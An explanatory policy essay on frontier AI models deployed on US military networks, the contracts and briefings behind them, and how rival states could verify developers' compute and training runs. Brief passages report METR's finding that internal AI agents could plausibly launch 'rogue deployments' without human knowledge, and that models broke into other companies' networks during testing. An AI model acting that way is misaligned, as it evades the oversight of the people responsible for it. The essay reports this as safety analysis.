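# What defense use of frontier AI tells governments, and what rival states would need to know

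## What are classified AI deployments and interstate transparency?

A classified AI deployment is a commercial AI model running on a classified network, a government computer network approved for secret or more sensitive information. Interstate transparency is when one state deliberately gives another information about its own capabilities or activities, usually to ease fears that it is preparing something hostile. Governments, most prominently the United States, now run some of the world's most capable AI models on their military networks. These governments mostly don't know enough about advanced AI to reassure a rival about it, because even a customer who knows a model well can know very little about what its maker is doing.

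The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs a portal named GenAI.mil, where its staff can use commercial AI models. The department's release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 1, 2026) reported that over 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months, sending tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents, which are models set to carry out a task over many steps. In early July, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the number of users had grown to almost 1.7 million. Google's Gemini was then the only model family on the portal. The department cannot tell from its count of prompts whether Google is training a successor to Gemini, on how many chips, or what the successor will be able to do.

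GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified work. The same limit applies on the classified networks, for which officials gave no usage figures in that release. The department has some other sources of information. In the contract papers behind The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), four AI companies promised briefings on matters such as "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". But a company can give such briefings without telling officials how it is currently using its own chips.

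### Models, training and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains such models. A model that was at the frontier in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers, is well behind it now.

Developers make a model in a training run, which often lasts months and occupies thousands of chips. The model starts as a very long list of numbers, called parameters. The chips feed it text, measure how far its predictions are from the actual text, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this many times. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so developers of closed models fear theft of the weights more than any other loss. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it is the only part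 of this process that a military user sees.

Both activities use compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI models. People count it in chips or in arithmetic operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single sum or product of two decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Inference takes roughly 2 × N FLOP for each token.

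A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or five weeks on 5,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Fifty million such answers, a plausible figure for GenAI.mil's first five months, would take about 10²² FLOP, or one six-hundredth of the training compute. Long documents and heavy use of agents would raise the real figure, perhaps a great deal. Even so, the log would record only how much the department had used a model, not any training.

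After a training run ends, the developer usually tests the new model for some time and may use it inside the company. The model is unreleased until customers can use it. Governments sometimes get access before the public does. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model before its public release. An agency with that kind of access learns about one model, but it would still have to ask what else the company had trained.

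### Impact Levels

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive the information they may hold is. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a guide to security requirements. Each level reflects both the sensitivity of the information and the damage that would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. IL2 is for public and other low-sensitivity data, and IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to protect. (Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.) IL5 is for controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection and for unclassified national security systems. IL6 is for information classified up to secret.

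DISA's scale stops at secret, and for anything above that the guide refers readers to cloud services that the intelligence agencies offer. The Pentagon still uses the label IL7 in its announcements, and Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes IL7 as covering top secret and other highly sensitive information.

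Two of DISA's rules affect what a government can see. DISA authorizes a particular cloud service, never the company as a whole. Its assessors examine that service's security posture, meaning how well the service and the company behind it are protected against theft, sabotage and intrusion. If the service runs on another firm's cloud, they examine that cloud too, and the main contractor must hold its subcontractors to the same authorization. Contract terms passed down this way are called flow-downs.

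The other rule requires that all the infrastructure of an IL6 service be dedicated to government use and separate from the provider's other systems, although DISA expects the service to be "an exact or close copy" of the commercial offering. This separation protects secrets, but it also limits what officials on the secret network can see, because they work with an isolated copy of a product while the developer trains the next model in data centers that the authorization does not cover.

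### Other transaction agreements

The four contracts of July 2025 were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules and which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Congress first allowed the Pentagon's advanced research agency to use them in 1989 and later extended them to the whole department. Annual commitments under these prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made these agreements the default for programs on the department's software acquisition pathway.

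These agreements are attractive because the two sides start from a "blank sheet of paper". A technology company that has never sold to the military can avoid the special accounting systems and intellectual property terms that deter such firms. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the department can buy the product at scale without another competition. GAO also found a risk of reduced accountability and transparency, since the usual oversight rules and paperwork don't apply.

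Because of this flexibility, no standard clause requires a developer to tell the Pentagon about its training runs, so officials get only the information they negotiate for. It also means they could negotiate for those disclosures without waiting for a change in the procurement rules.

### US military AI deals, 2025–2026

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, to build prototypes that used AI agents for military work. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which the department was not obliged to spend.

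Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reports that Anthropic was the first of these companies to have its models on classified networks. The models were deployed through Palantir, the contractor for Maven, which military staff use for intelligence and targeting. For unclassified work, the War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil on December 9 with a government version of Gemini certified for IL5.

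OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published parts of it the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software itself and OpenAI engineers with security clearances assist the government. An update on March 2 added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

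On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put AI on IL6 and IL7 networks with eight companies: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the effort, distinguished between closed-model companies, open-source providers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract and others were still settling details, so the announcement did not mean that all eight companies' models were already running. The department did not disclose start dates or payments, and DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight had full authorization.

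OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31, also at IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September, after a dispute over limits on military use, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to an estimate Michael gave reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster.

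Within about fourteen months, the department went from four prototype awards to a shifting group of suppliers, and dropped the supplier whose models were the first on classified networks. Any arrangement that relied on a single supplier for information about frontier AI would have failed in that time.

### Confidence-building measures

States have long used confidence-building measures, such as notifying rivals of military activity or exchanging data, to reduce each other's fear of hidden preparations. The classic Cold War example is advance notice of military exercises. An army massing for an exercise looks much like one massing for an attack, and the Soviet Union and its allies held exercises around Czechoslovakia shortly before invading it in 1968.

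In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of major exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice was to give the exercise's purpose, place and dates, and the type and number of forces taking part. Such a notice is a declaration, meaning a statement of what a state has or does that others may then try to check. Verification means checking a declaration without having to trust whoever made it. The Helsinki text provided for little verification, since inviting foreign observers was voluntary. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice to 42 days, and gave the signatories a right to inspect on the ground.

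The design rested on the obvious, unwritten assumption that the state giving notice owned and commanded what it was declaring. Its general staff had planned the exercise and knew how many divisions would take part. Private firms built many of the tanks on the Western side, but governments ordered them, and armies took delivery and counted them. A government might still lie in its notice, but it would not need a company to supply the information.

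That assumption does not hold for frontier AI. A developer decides for its own commercial reasons when to start a training run and how large to make it, using chips it owns or rents. The defense ministry is one of many customers for the finished product. Suppose Washington wanted to notify Beijing of every training run above some number of FLOP. It would have to get the figures from the companies, verify them, and decide whether it was free to share what the companies regard as trade secrets. Beijing would also have reason to doubt the figures, because a training run is far harder to see from a satellite than a tank division.

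States can make declarations about what private companies own. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare commercial chemical plants that handle certain substances. To do this, they first had to pass domestic laws requiring the plants' owners to report to them. For AI, a defense contract is one place to put a similar requirement, since the government is already negotiating with the company and paying it.

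Whether it is a good place depends on the answers to three questions. What does a government learn about a developer by running its models on classified networks? What would a rival state need to know before it felt any safer? And how far could contract terms narrow the gap between what the government learns and what the rival needs to know? Those terms could be a reporting clause, which requires the developer to give the government stated information, or a release clause, which sets what the government may pass to another state and in what form.

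## What does a government learn by running a developer's models on classified networks?

The Pentagon learns most about finished models, how its own staff use them, and the security of the systems that run them, because it handles these itself. Developers have also promised it briefings, which are its most likely source of information about future models. The developers see less of the military's work than one might expect.

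### Test results

Before the department puts a new version of Anthropic's Claude into service, it and its cloud providers test the model themselves. The fullest public account of this testing is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27 in Anthropic's suit against the department. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with reference results from models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. So the department holds the results and decides how much of them to share with Anthropic.

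Most of these facts come from evidence Anthropic submitted. The department did not dispute them, even though it was arguing that Claude was a security risk and could have strengthened its case by showing that its own tests were weak.

A deployed Claude model does not change. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Officials test each replacement, so over several versions they can build a record of how quickly finished models improve at military tasks. The public can track the commercial models in much the same way, but lacks the military test material and access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the department has used since March 2025.

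Officials can infer little from a test score about how a developer made the model. If they could also inspect the weights on the host cloud, they could count the parameters, N. But they would not find the number of training tokens, D, so they could not use the formula 6 × N × D to estimate the training compute. Training the same model on four times as much text takes four times the compute, yet the finished file is the same size. The weights also would not show how many chips the company is using today.

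It is also unclear how thoroughly the department as a whole tests models. In 2025 DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether it had vetted the four companies' models before making the July awards, and did not get a full answer. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its agency-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm. Their concern extends to drones and targeting systems that have little to do with chatbots, so their finding doesn't contradict the court's account of how the department tests Claude. But it does suggest that a model tested carefully before approval may not be tested carefully again when it is used in a particular weapon or targeting tool.

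In a memo of March 2, 2026, the department's under secretary Emil Michael warned that officials would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The court found nothing in the record to explain why testing before deployment would miss such faults. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On that view, officials can judge any supplier's model by how it behaves in tests, but must rely on the company for whatever the tests don't show.

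### Usage records

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read those scores or the department's prompts. The company's limits on use, including bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, are promises in a contract. The court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the department uses the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a filing to a second court in which the company said it also has no "kill switch" for a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

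On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of an AI platform that ran Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He had no record of this decision, so he can only have meant how such decisions are supposed to be made.

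Anthropic's knowledge of military use seems to come mostly from conversation. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. In a military case, an Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a particular operation, and Michael later cited the comment as evidence that Anthropic was questioning the military's decisions. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the task. Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. Developers that get this reaction will presumably ask fewer questions about military use.

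Anthropic would have learned more under an arrangement that, according to Michael, its leaders suggested in December 2025. The department could have called them in real time to request exceptions to the limits on use, and from each call Anthropic would have learned something about an operation under way or about to start. Michael described the suggestion as a demand for an approval role in the chain of command, and it became part of the case against the company.

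The department is better placed, because it or its contractors control the systems that hold the records. But much of the use takes place inside other firms' products. Defense contractors build Claude into the tools they sell, and Toh and Ayoub mention a plan by the software company Applied Intuition to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. The firm that assembles such a product may hold the most useful logs. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor how proprietary systems perform. The military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, and its unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023, so few people even within the department can have an overview.

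Officials could use a complete set of logs to learn how much their own forces rely on a model, what they use it for, and how often it fails. The record would be valuable and very sensitive, and it would cover only the government's own use of the model.

### Security posture

Security checks are the one part of the process in which officials routinely examine the company as well as its product. In June 2025 Claude received approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5 and for the "High" level of FedRAMP, the government-wide program that approves cloud services. Those approvals cover a service, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency also vetted Anthropic itself for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to take on classified work. To grant one, the agency examines who owns the company, what foreign ties it has and who its senior managers are.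 Individual employees need clearances too.

The government thus learns who owns the company, who has access to secrets, and how one copy of the model is protected. An ordinary customer would not get this information, and the government can get it without inspecting the company's training clusters.

The duty to report incidents is limited in a similar way. A federal regulation, 32 CFR part 236, requires contractors, including those working under other transaction agreements, to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects systems holding protected defense information. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased model from a commercial data center that held no such information, this rule alone would probably not oblige the developer to tell the Pentagon, even though the theft might matter far more than the loss of a few military documents. The rule is just as unlikely to cover accidents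 in a developer's own tests. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

The department had good security information from that 18-month vetting throughout its dispute with Anthropic, but this did not settle whether it trusted the company. Before March 2026 it had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic. That month it formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and its lawyers ended up resting the case largely on "trust". The district court overturned the designation in August, but in September a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation under another law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

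### The released contract papers

Until September 2026, the public had to guess at most of what the companies had agreed to tell the government. That month The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers cover the four agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. Only OpenAI's include a contract for deployment on classified networks, and the government had not yet released the equivalent papers for the other companies. Even less is public about the agreements the department announced with eight companies on May 1. In a July letter to the Secretary of Defense, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had given "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

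All four of the 2025 agreements contain an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the department may give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the department's AI strategies and brief it on "frontier AI model performance", case studies of current or likely future applications, or "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

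One stated aim of this exchange is the "iterative refinement" of frontier models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. But if a developer refines its model on the department's own test material, later scores on that material will make the model look better than it is, so officials will have to withhold some tests from the developer.

The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they try to predict what could go wrong with AI. The stated reason is that developers have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology, so they can help officials understand the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" and "avoid strategic surprise". This is the closest any released wording comes to the subject of unreleased models.

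Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that AI companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts. She said the forecasts favor risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection is about conflicts of interest, so it applies even if the forecasts turn out to be right. When an official hears that the next model will be dangerous, it is hard to tell whether the claim is meant to warn the government or to promote the model.

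Under OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, company engineers are to work alongside government staff and help them install and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field. The engineers will see the military's work up close, and officials will be able to question them every day. But an engineer who helps a headquarters use a model may know nothing about the company's next training run, and is probably not allowed to discuss it.

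The government redacted much of the rest, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Later versions of the 2025 contracts include new deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions. It also blacked out all of a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. Judging by the title alone, the section could cover OpenAI's oversight of the military's use or the military's oversight of OpenAI's system. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but their contracts for classified networks remain unreleased and may contain one.

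One of the released documents may be a draft rather than an executed contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the document, numbered P00003, which calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft, and OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had rejected the language and the department had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the papers bore a draft marking, and a separate paper shows both parties signing a version with that number on February 6. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the correct version would follow.

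The disputed phrase matters less to what officials learn than the task it belongs to, the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of these models. The February 27 contract has the same heading, so OpenAI had apparently agreed to some form of testing and adjustment of special models for national security work, though all the text beneath the heading is redacted. If officials take part, they may get to watch a developer modify a model. That would bring them closer to training than anything else in the papers, though the company would be adapting a model it had already built.

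### What OpenAI published

OpenAI published selected parts of its February agreement to show that the military could not misuse its models. These terms mostly concern what the company can see and control. The deployment is cloud-only, so the models never run on devices in the field. OpenAI has full discretion over the "safety stack", the layers of software that check what goes into and comes out of the model. These include classifiers, which sort prompts or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds. The company says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", in addition to the engineers who assist the government.

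If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic could, because it keeps its own software running between the user and the model. Anthropic could not observe its model after handing it over. OpenAI has not said whether the classifiers' results ever leave the classified network or who may read them. Presumably only cleared employees can, and they could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had read. A few people at OpenAI would then know how the military was using the model, but the chief executive might be able to say no more than Amodei did.

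A classifier also has little information about how a model's output will be used. If an analyst asks a model to sort a list of buildings by how recently satellites photographed them, the request looks harmless, and the classifier cannot determine whether the list will be used for a maintenance schedule or a strike plan. Amodei criticized the whole design more harshly. In an internal memo, later published by the press and quoted in the court's order, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day it won the work his own company had lost, so his judgment should be discounted somewhat, but OpenAI has not published the evidence needed to test it.

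The published terms are not quite the contract, either. OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance on March 2, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had not yet formally signed it.

The terms let the government use the system for "all lawful purposes". They also repeat an existing Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the department will generate more test results. They state no right to see training records, the company's use of compute, or its unreleased models. This fits the public argument of that winter, which was about whether a company could limit what the military does with a model, not about what the military may know about the company.

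However, according to OpenAI's post, the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from the AI companies, the cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue on emerging AI capabilities". Officials could learn a lot there if the companies were willing to talk, but few executives would describe their next model in front of competitors.

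### How far the briefings reach

These arrangements arguably already give Washington some of what a rival would want to know. The companies agreed to brief officials on likely future applications and on where the technology is heading, and the risk exercises concern models that are coming soon. When OpenAI won its first Pentagon contract, The Washington Times reported that the company had told its government customers to expect insight into its future plans. Anthropic has gone further. It briefed senior officials at several agencies about Mythos, its most capable model at the time, before anyone outside the company could use it. A rival state would have been very interested in what those officials learned.

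The wording requires much less of the companies than this. The subjects of the briefings are joined by "or", so a company appears to meet the requirement if it describes the performance of a model already on sale. If it chooses to discuss the future, it must give officials "projections" of "trends", which are forecasts about the field, but it need not mention its own plans.

A developer with a training run under way on 100,000 chips, due to finish in three months, could satisfy the clause with either of two briefings. It could send a researcher to the Pentagon with charts of how training compute has grown across the industry and an estimate for next year. Or it could give officials the planned FLOP of its own run, the start and end dates, and early test results. After the first briefing, officials would not know that the run existed. They could ask whether one was under way, but nothing in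 the released wording would require the developer to answer or let officials check what it told them.

The language on risk forecasting is more relevant but no stricter. Developers "can help" the department understand the risks of coming models, but the text sets no minimum for what they must reveal. A company could run the whole exercise on an invented model. Participants might still get a good sense of what worries its researchers, and an experienced official could guess why.

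The government may have learned more than the released wording suggests. The redacted deliverables may include firmer duties for the companies. The papers also record only what the companies agreed to provide, and their staff may have said more in meetings. Companies that want more government business have reason to share more than they agreed to, at least when the news is good.

The Mythos briefings are the best evidence for this hopeful view, but the court's order mentions no contractual duty behind them, and Anthropic chose when to speak and what to cover. The company was already preparing to release the model by then, so officials heard about the training run after most of the work was done. Under the released terms, a developer could complete the same kind of run, use the model internally for months, and brief the Pentagon during that time only on industry trends. Proposed reporting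 duties for contractors would take some of these choices away from the companies.

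## What would a rival state need to know about frontier AI development?

What such reporting duties should cover depends on what a rival state fears, because different facts would ease different fears. Beijing may fear that American developers are secretly well ahead, that one of them has started an enormous training run without telling anyone, or that a company is already using a dangerous system internally. Washington may fear the same of Chinese developers.

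### What each fear calls for

A government that suspects a secret lead can begin by testing the other side's products, most of which it can obtain. These tests set only a lower limit on the other side's capabilities, because a developer may have a better model that it has not released. The government would need test results for each developer's most capable model, released or not. It would also want to know how much compute each developer controls, since this affects how fast the lead can grow.

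A state that fears a hidden training run needs to know how many AI chips the other side has, where they are and what they have been used for. If the other side admits to the run, the state would want to know its size and end date. But the end date can alarm a rival as easily as calm it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mentions a model by Bas and Coe of a weaker state acquiring new weapons, in which the estimated time to completion predicts a preventive war better than the existence of the program does. A rival that learns of a powerful new AI model two weeks before its completion has little time to negotiate.

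Some evidence supports the fear of a dangerous system in internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' own agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet have made such deployments hard to stop, but METR expected them to get substantially better at this within months. A rival worried about such a system would need to know what it can do, how widely the company uses it, and how closely people watch it.

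The companies took part voluntarily, and each could drop out silently or redact information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider central. So a rival state could take the published findings fairly seriously, but could not take reassurance from the absence of worse ones.

A rival with all of these fears would want to know:

- how many AI chips each developer controls, and where they are
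- how the developer has been using them
- the size and end date of its largest training runs
- test results for its most capable model, including any unreleased one
- how the company uses that model internally, and who oversees it

### Checking a developer's declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what someone would have to check before a rival could believe statements like these. In its scheme, every organization that owns or uses large amounts of AI compute declares what it has and how it uses it. A verifier, which could be a government body or a third party, then makes four checks.

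| What the verifier checks | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|
| The developer really did what it declared | Declare a harmless model after training a different one |
| The declared activity obeys the agreed rules | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it skipped a required test |
| The declared data centers have no other large use | Train an extra model in hours that the logs leave out |
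| The developer has no hidden data centers or large stocks of chips | Send chips to a site it never declared |

The scheme developed from how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material. The agency checks whether a state's declaration is correct and then whether it is complete, because a correct declaration can still omit the one facility that matters.

A developer that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to get past, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false log nine times in ten but a hidden data center only twice in ten, the developer would do better to keep accurate logs and build a hidden data center.

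Baker and colleagues base their scheme on compute because it is the easiest ingredient of AI to account for. Training data and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up very little space. Electricity is hard to hide but has many other uses. AI chips are specialized, and thousands of them need a large data center. The scheme covers only "large-scale" activity, defined as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A much lower limit would be intrusive, because 100 high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 AI chips of the same generation. A verifier looking for tens of chips would therefore have to monitor people who play video games.

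The declarations would include model weights, training data, usage data and code. No company would hand these to a foreign government, and the rival doesn't need to see them. Baker and colleagues propose that secure hardware test the material and report as little as a pass or a fail. The rival therefore has to learn much less than must be checked.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three policy goals: locating AI compute, verifying that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and verifying that model evaluations are authentic. To locate compute, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A rival that looked only for giant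 data centers could miss a run that used a dozen smaller ones.

Inspectors who track chips can also be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme to ship servers illegally to China and set up non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would have reported that all the servers were there.

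The goal of authentic evaluations addresses another form of deception, in which a developer could run the agreed tests on a weaker model and present the results as those of its best. A rival can use a test score only if it has reason to believe the score came from the model the developer named.

Scher and Thiergart chose these goals to show the range of possible methods, and do not claim that these are the best goals. They think an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But they think the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so they use a training run's compute as a stand-in for its risk.

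### Counting a training run

Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that a cloud provider would use to work out how much computing each customer has done. It works equally well for a single training run:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of its theoretical top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

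Take the developer from the end of the last section, which had 100,000 chips busy with a run that few outsiders knew about. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, utilization is 40%, and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 10⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is about fifty times the training compute of the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in the first section.

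A rival could find some of these numbers without much help. Manufacturers publish the peak speed of their chips, and purchase records would give the number of chips. Utilization is harder to find because only those who run the chips can measure it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a cloud provider without a direct measurement could assume a standard value, or estimate the FLOP total from power consumption. The same run comes to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at an assumed utilization of 30%, and 3.9 × 10²⁶ at 50%.

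FLOP, which counts total operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. The developer's 100,000 chips have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second whether they are training a model or idle. A rival worried about next year's lead would care most about this capacity, while one worried about a hidden training run would want to know the total FLOP the chips had performed.

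### Why it takes more to show that nothing happened

To show that it trained a model in the way it describes, the developer can produce the records of that one run, and a verifier can repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues need only one of their four checks for a claim like this, the check that the declared activity took place, so the verifier doesn't have to know what the developer's other chips were doing.

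If the developer wants to show that it has trained nothing larger, the records of the admitted run are of little use, because nobody disputes that run. The verifier has to account for all the other work the developer's chips did over the whole period, and then establish that there are no more chips elsewhere. Verifying a broad claim of this kind, covering everything the developer trained or deployed, requires all four checks to succeed.

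Even very good records can leave enough compute unexplained to allow a violation. Over 90 days, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If the developer can explain 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours equal 5,000 chips running for the full 90 days. At 40% utilization, those chips would supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model twice. Baker and colleagues would count this gap by itself as large-scale activity.

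Whether the gap matters depends on what the developer claimed. If it promised only that it had no undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the unexplained hours would be too few to break that promise, because they would cover less than a sixth of such a run. Scher and Thiergart write that a data center would have to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. They also warn that distributed training weakens this argument. In theory, a government that controlled seven developers, each with the same 5% gap, could combine the unexplained hours into one run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

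These 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a rival that received quarterly reports might learn of the run two months after it ended. Monthly reports would shorten the delay, but Baker and colleagues estimate that costs rise roughly in line with the frequency of checks.

Governments can reduce the work of verification by making narrower promises. To verify a cap on how much compute a developer owns, inspectors need to search for hidden clusters but can ignore what the declared ones are doing. To verify a promise about training alone, they can establish how much compute went into training and examine only that part. This shortcut is getting less reliable because developers increasingly use finished models to write training data for new ones, and that work looks like ordinary inference in a log.

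### What a FLOP total leaves out

The figure of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP measures the computation used in training and only loosely indicates how capable the resulting model is. By the rule of thumb from the first section, 6 × N × D, the same total could train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 52 trillion tokens, or one with 2 trillion parameters on 26 trillion tokens. The two models would differ in cost and probably in ability.

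Algorithms matter more. If a developer finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, its next run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP can do what would have taken 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method, but the reported compute does not change. Baker and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to keep making any fixed limit easier to break, and doubt that states could maintain one indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems closely, so that others have time to prepare defenses before the same abilities spread.

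The total also doesn't show what data the model was trained on. A model trained on a large collection of biological sequences may be dangerous in ways that a model of the same size trained on novels is not. The total also leaves out much of what happens after the main run, when developers train the model further on selected examples or reward it for solving problems. Scher and Thiergart focus on the main run but expect that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and inference too.

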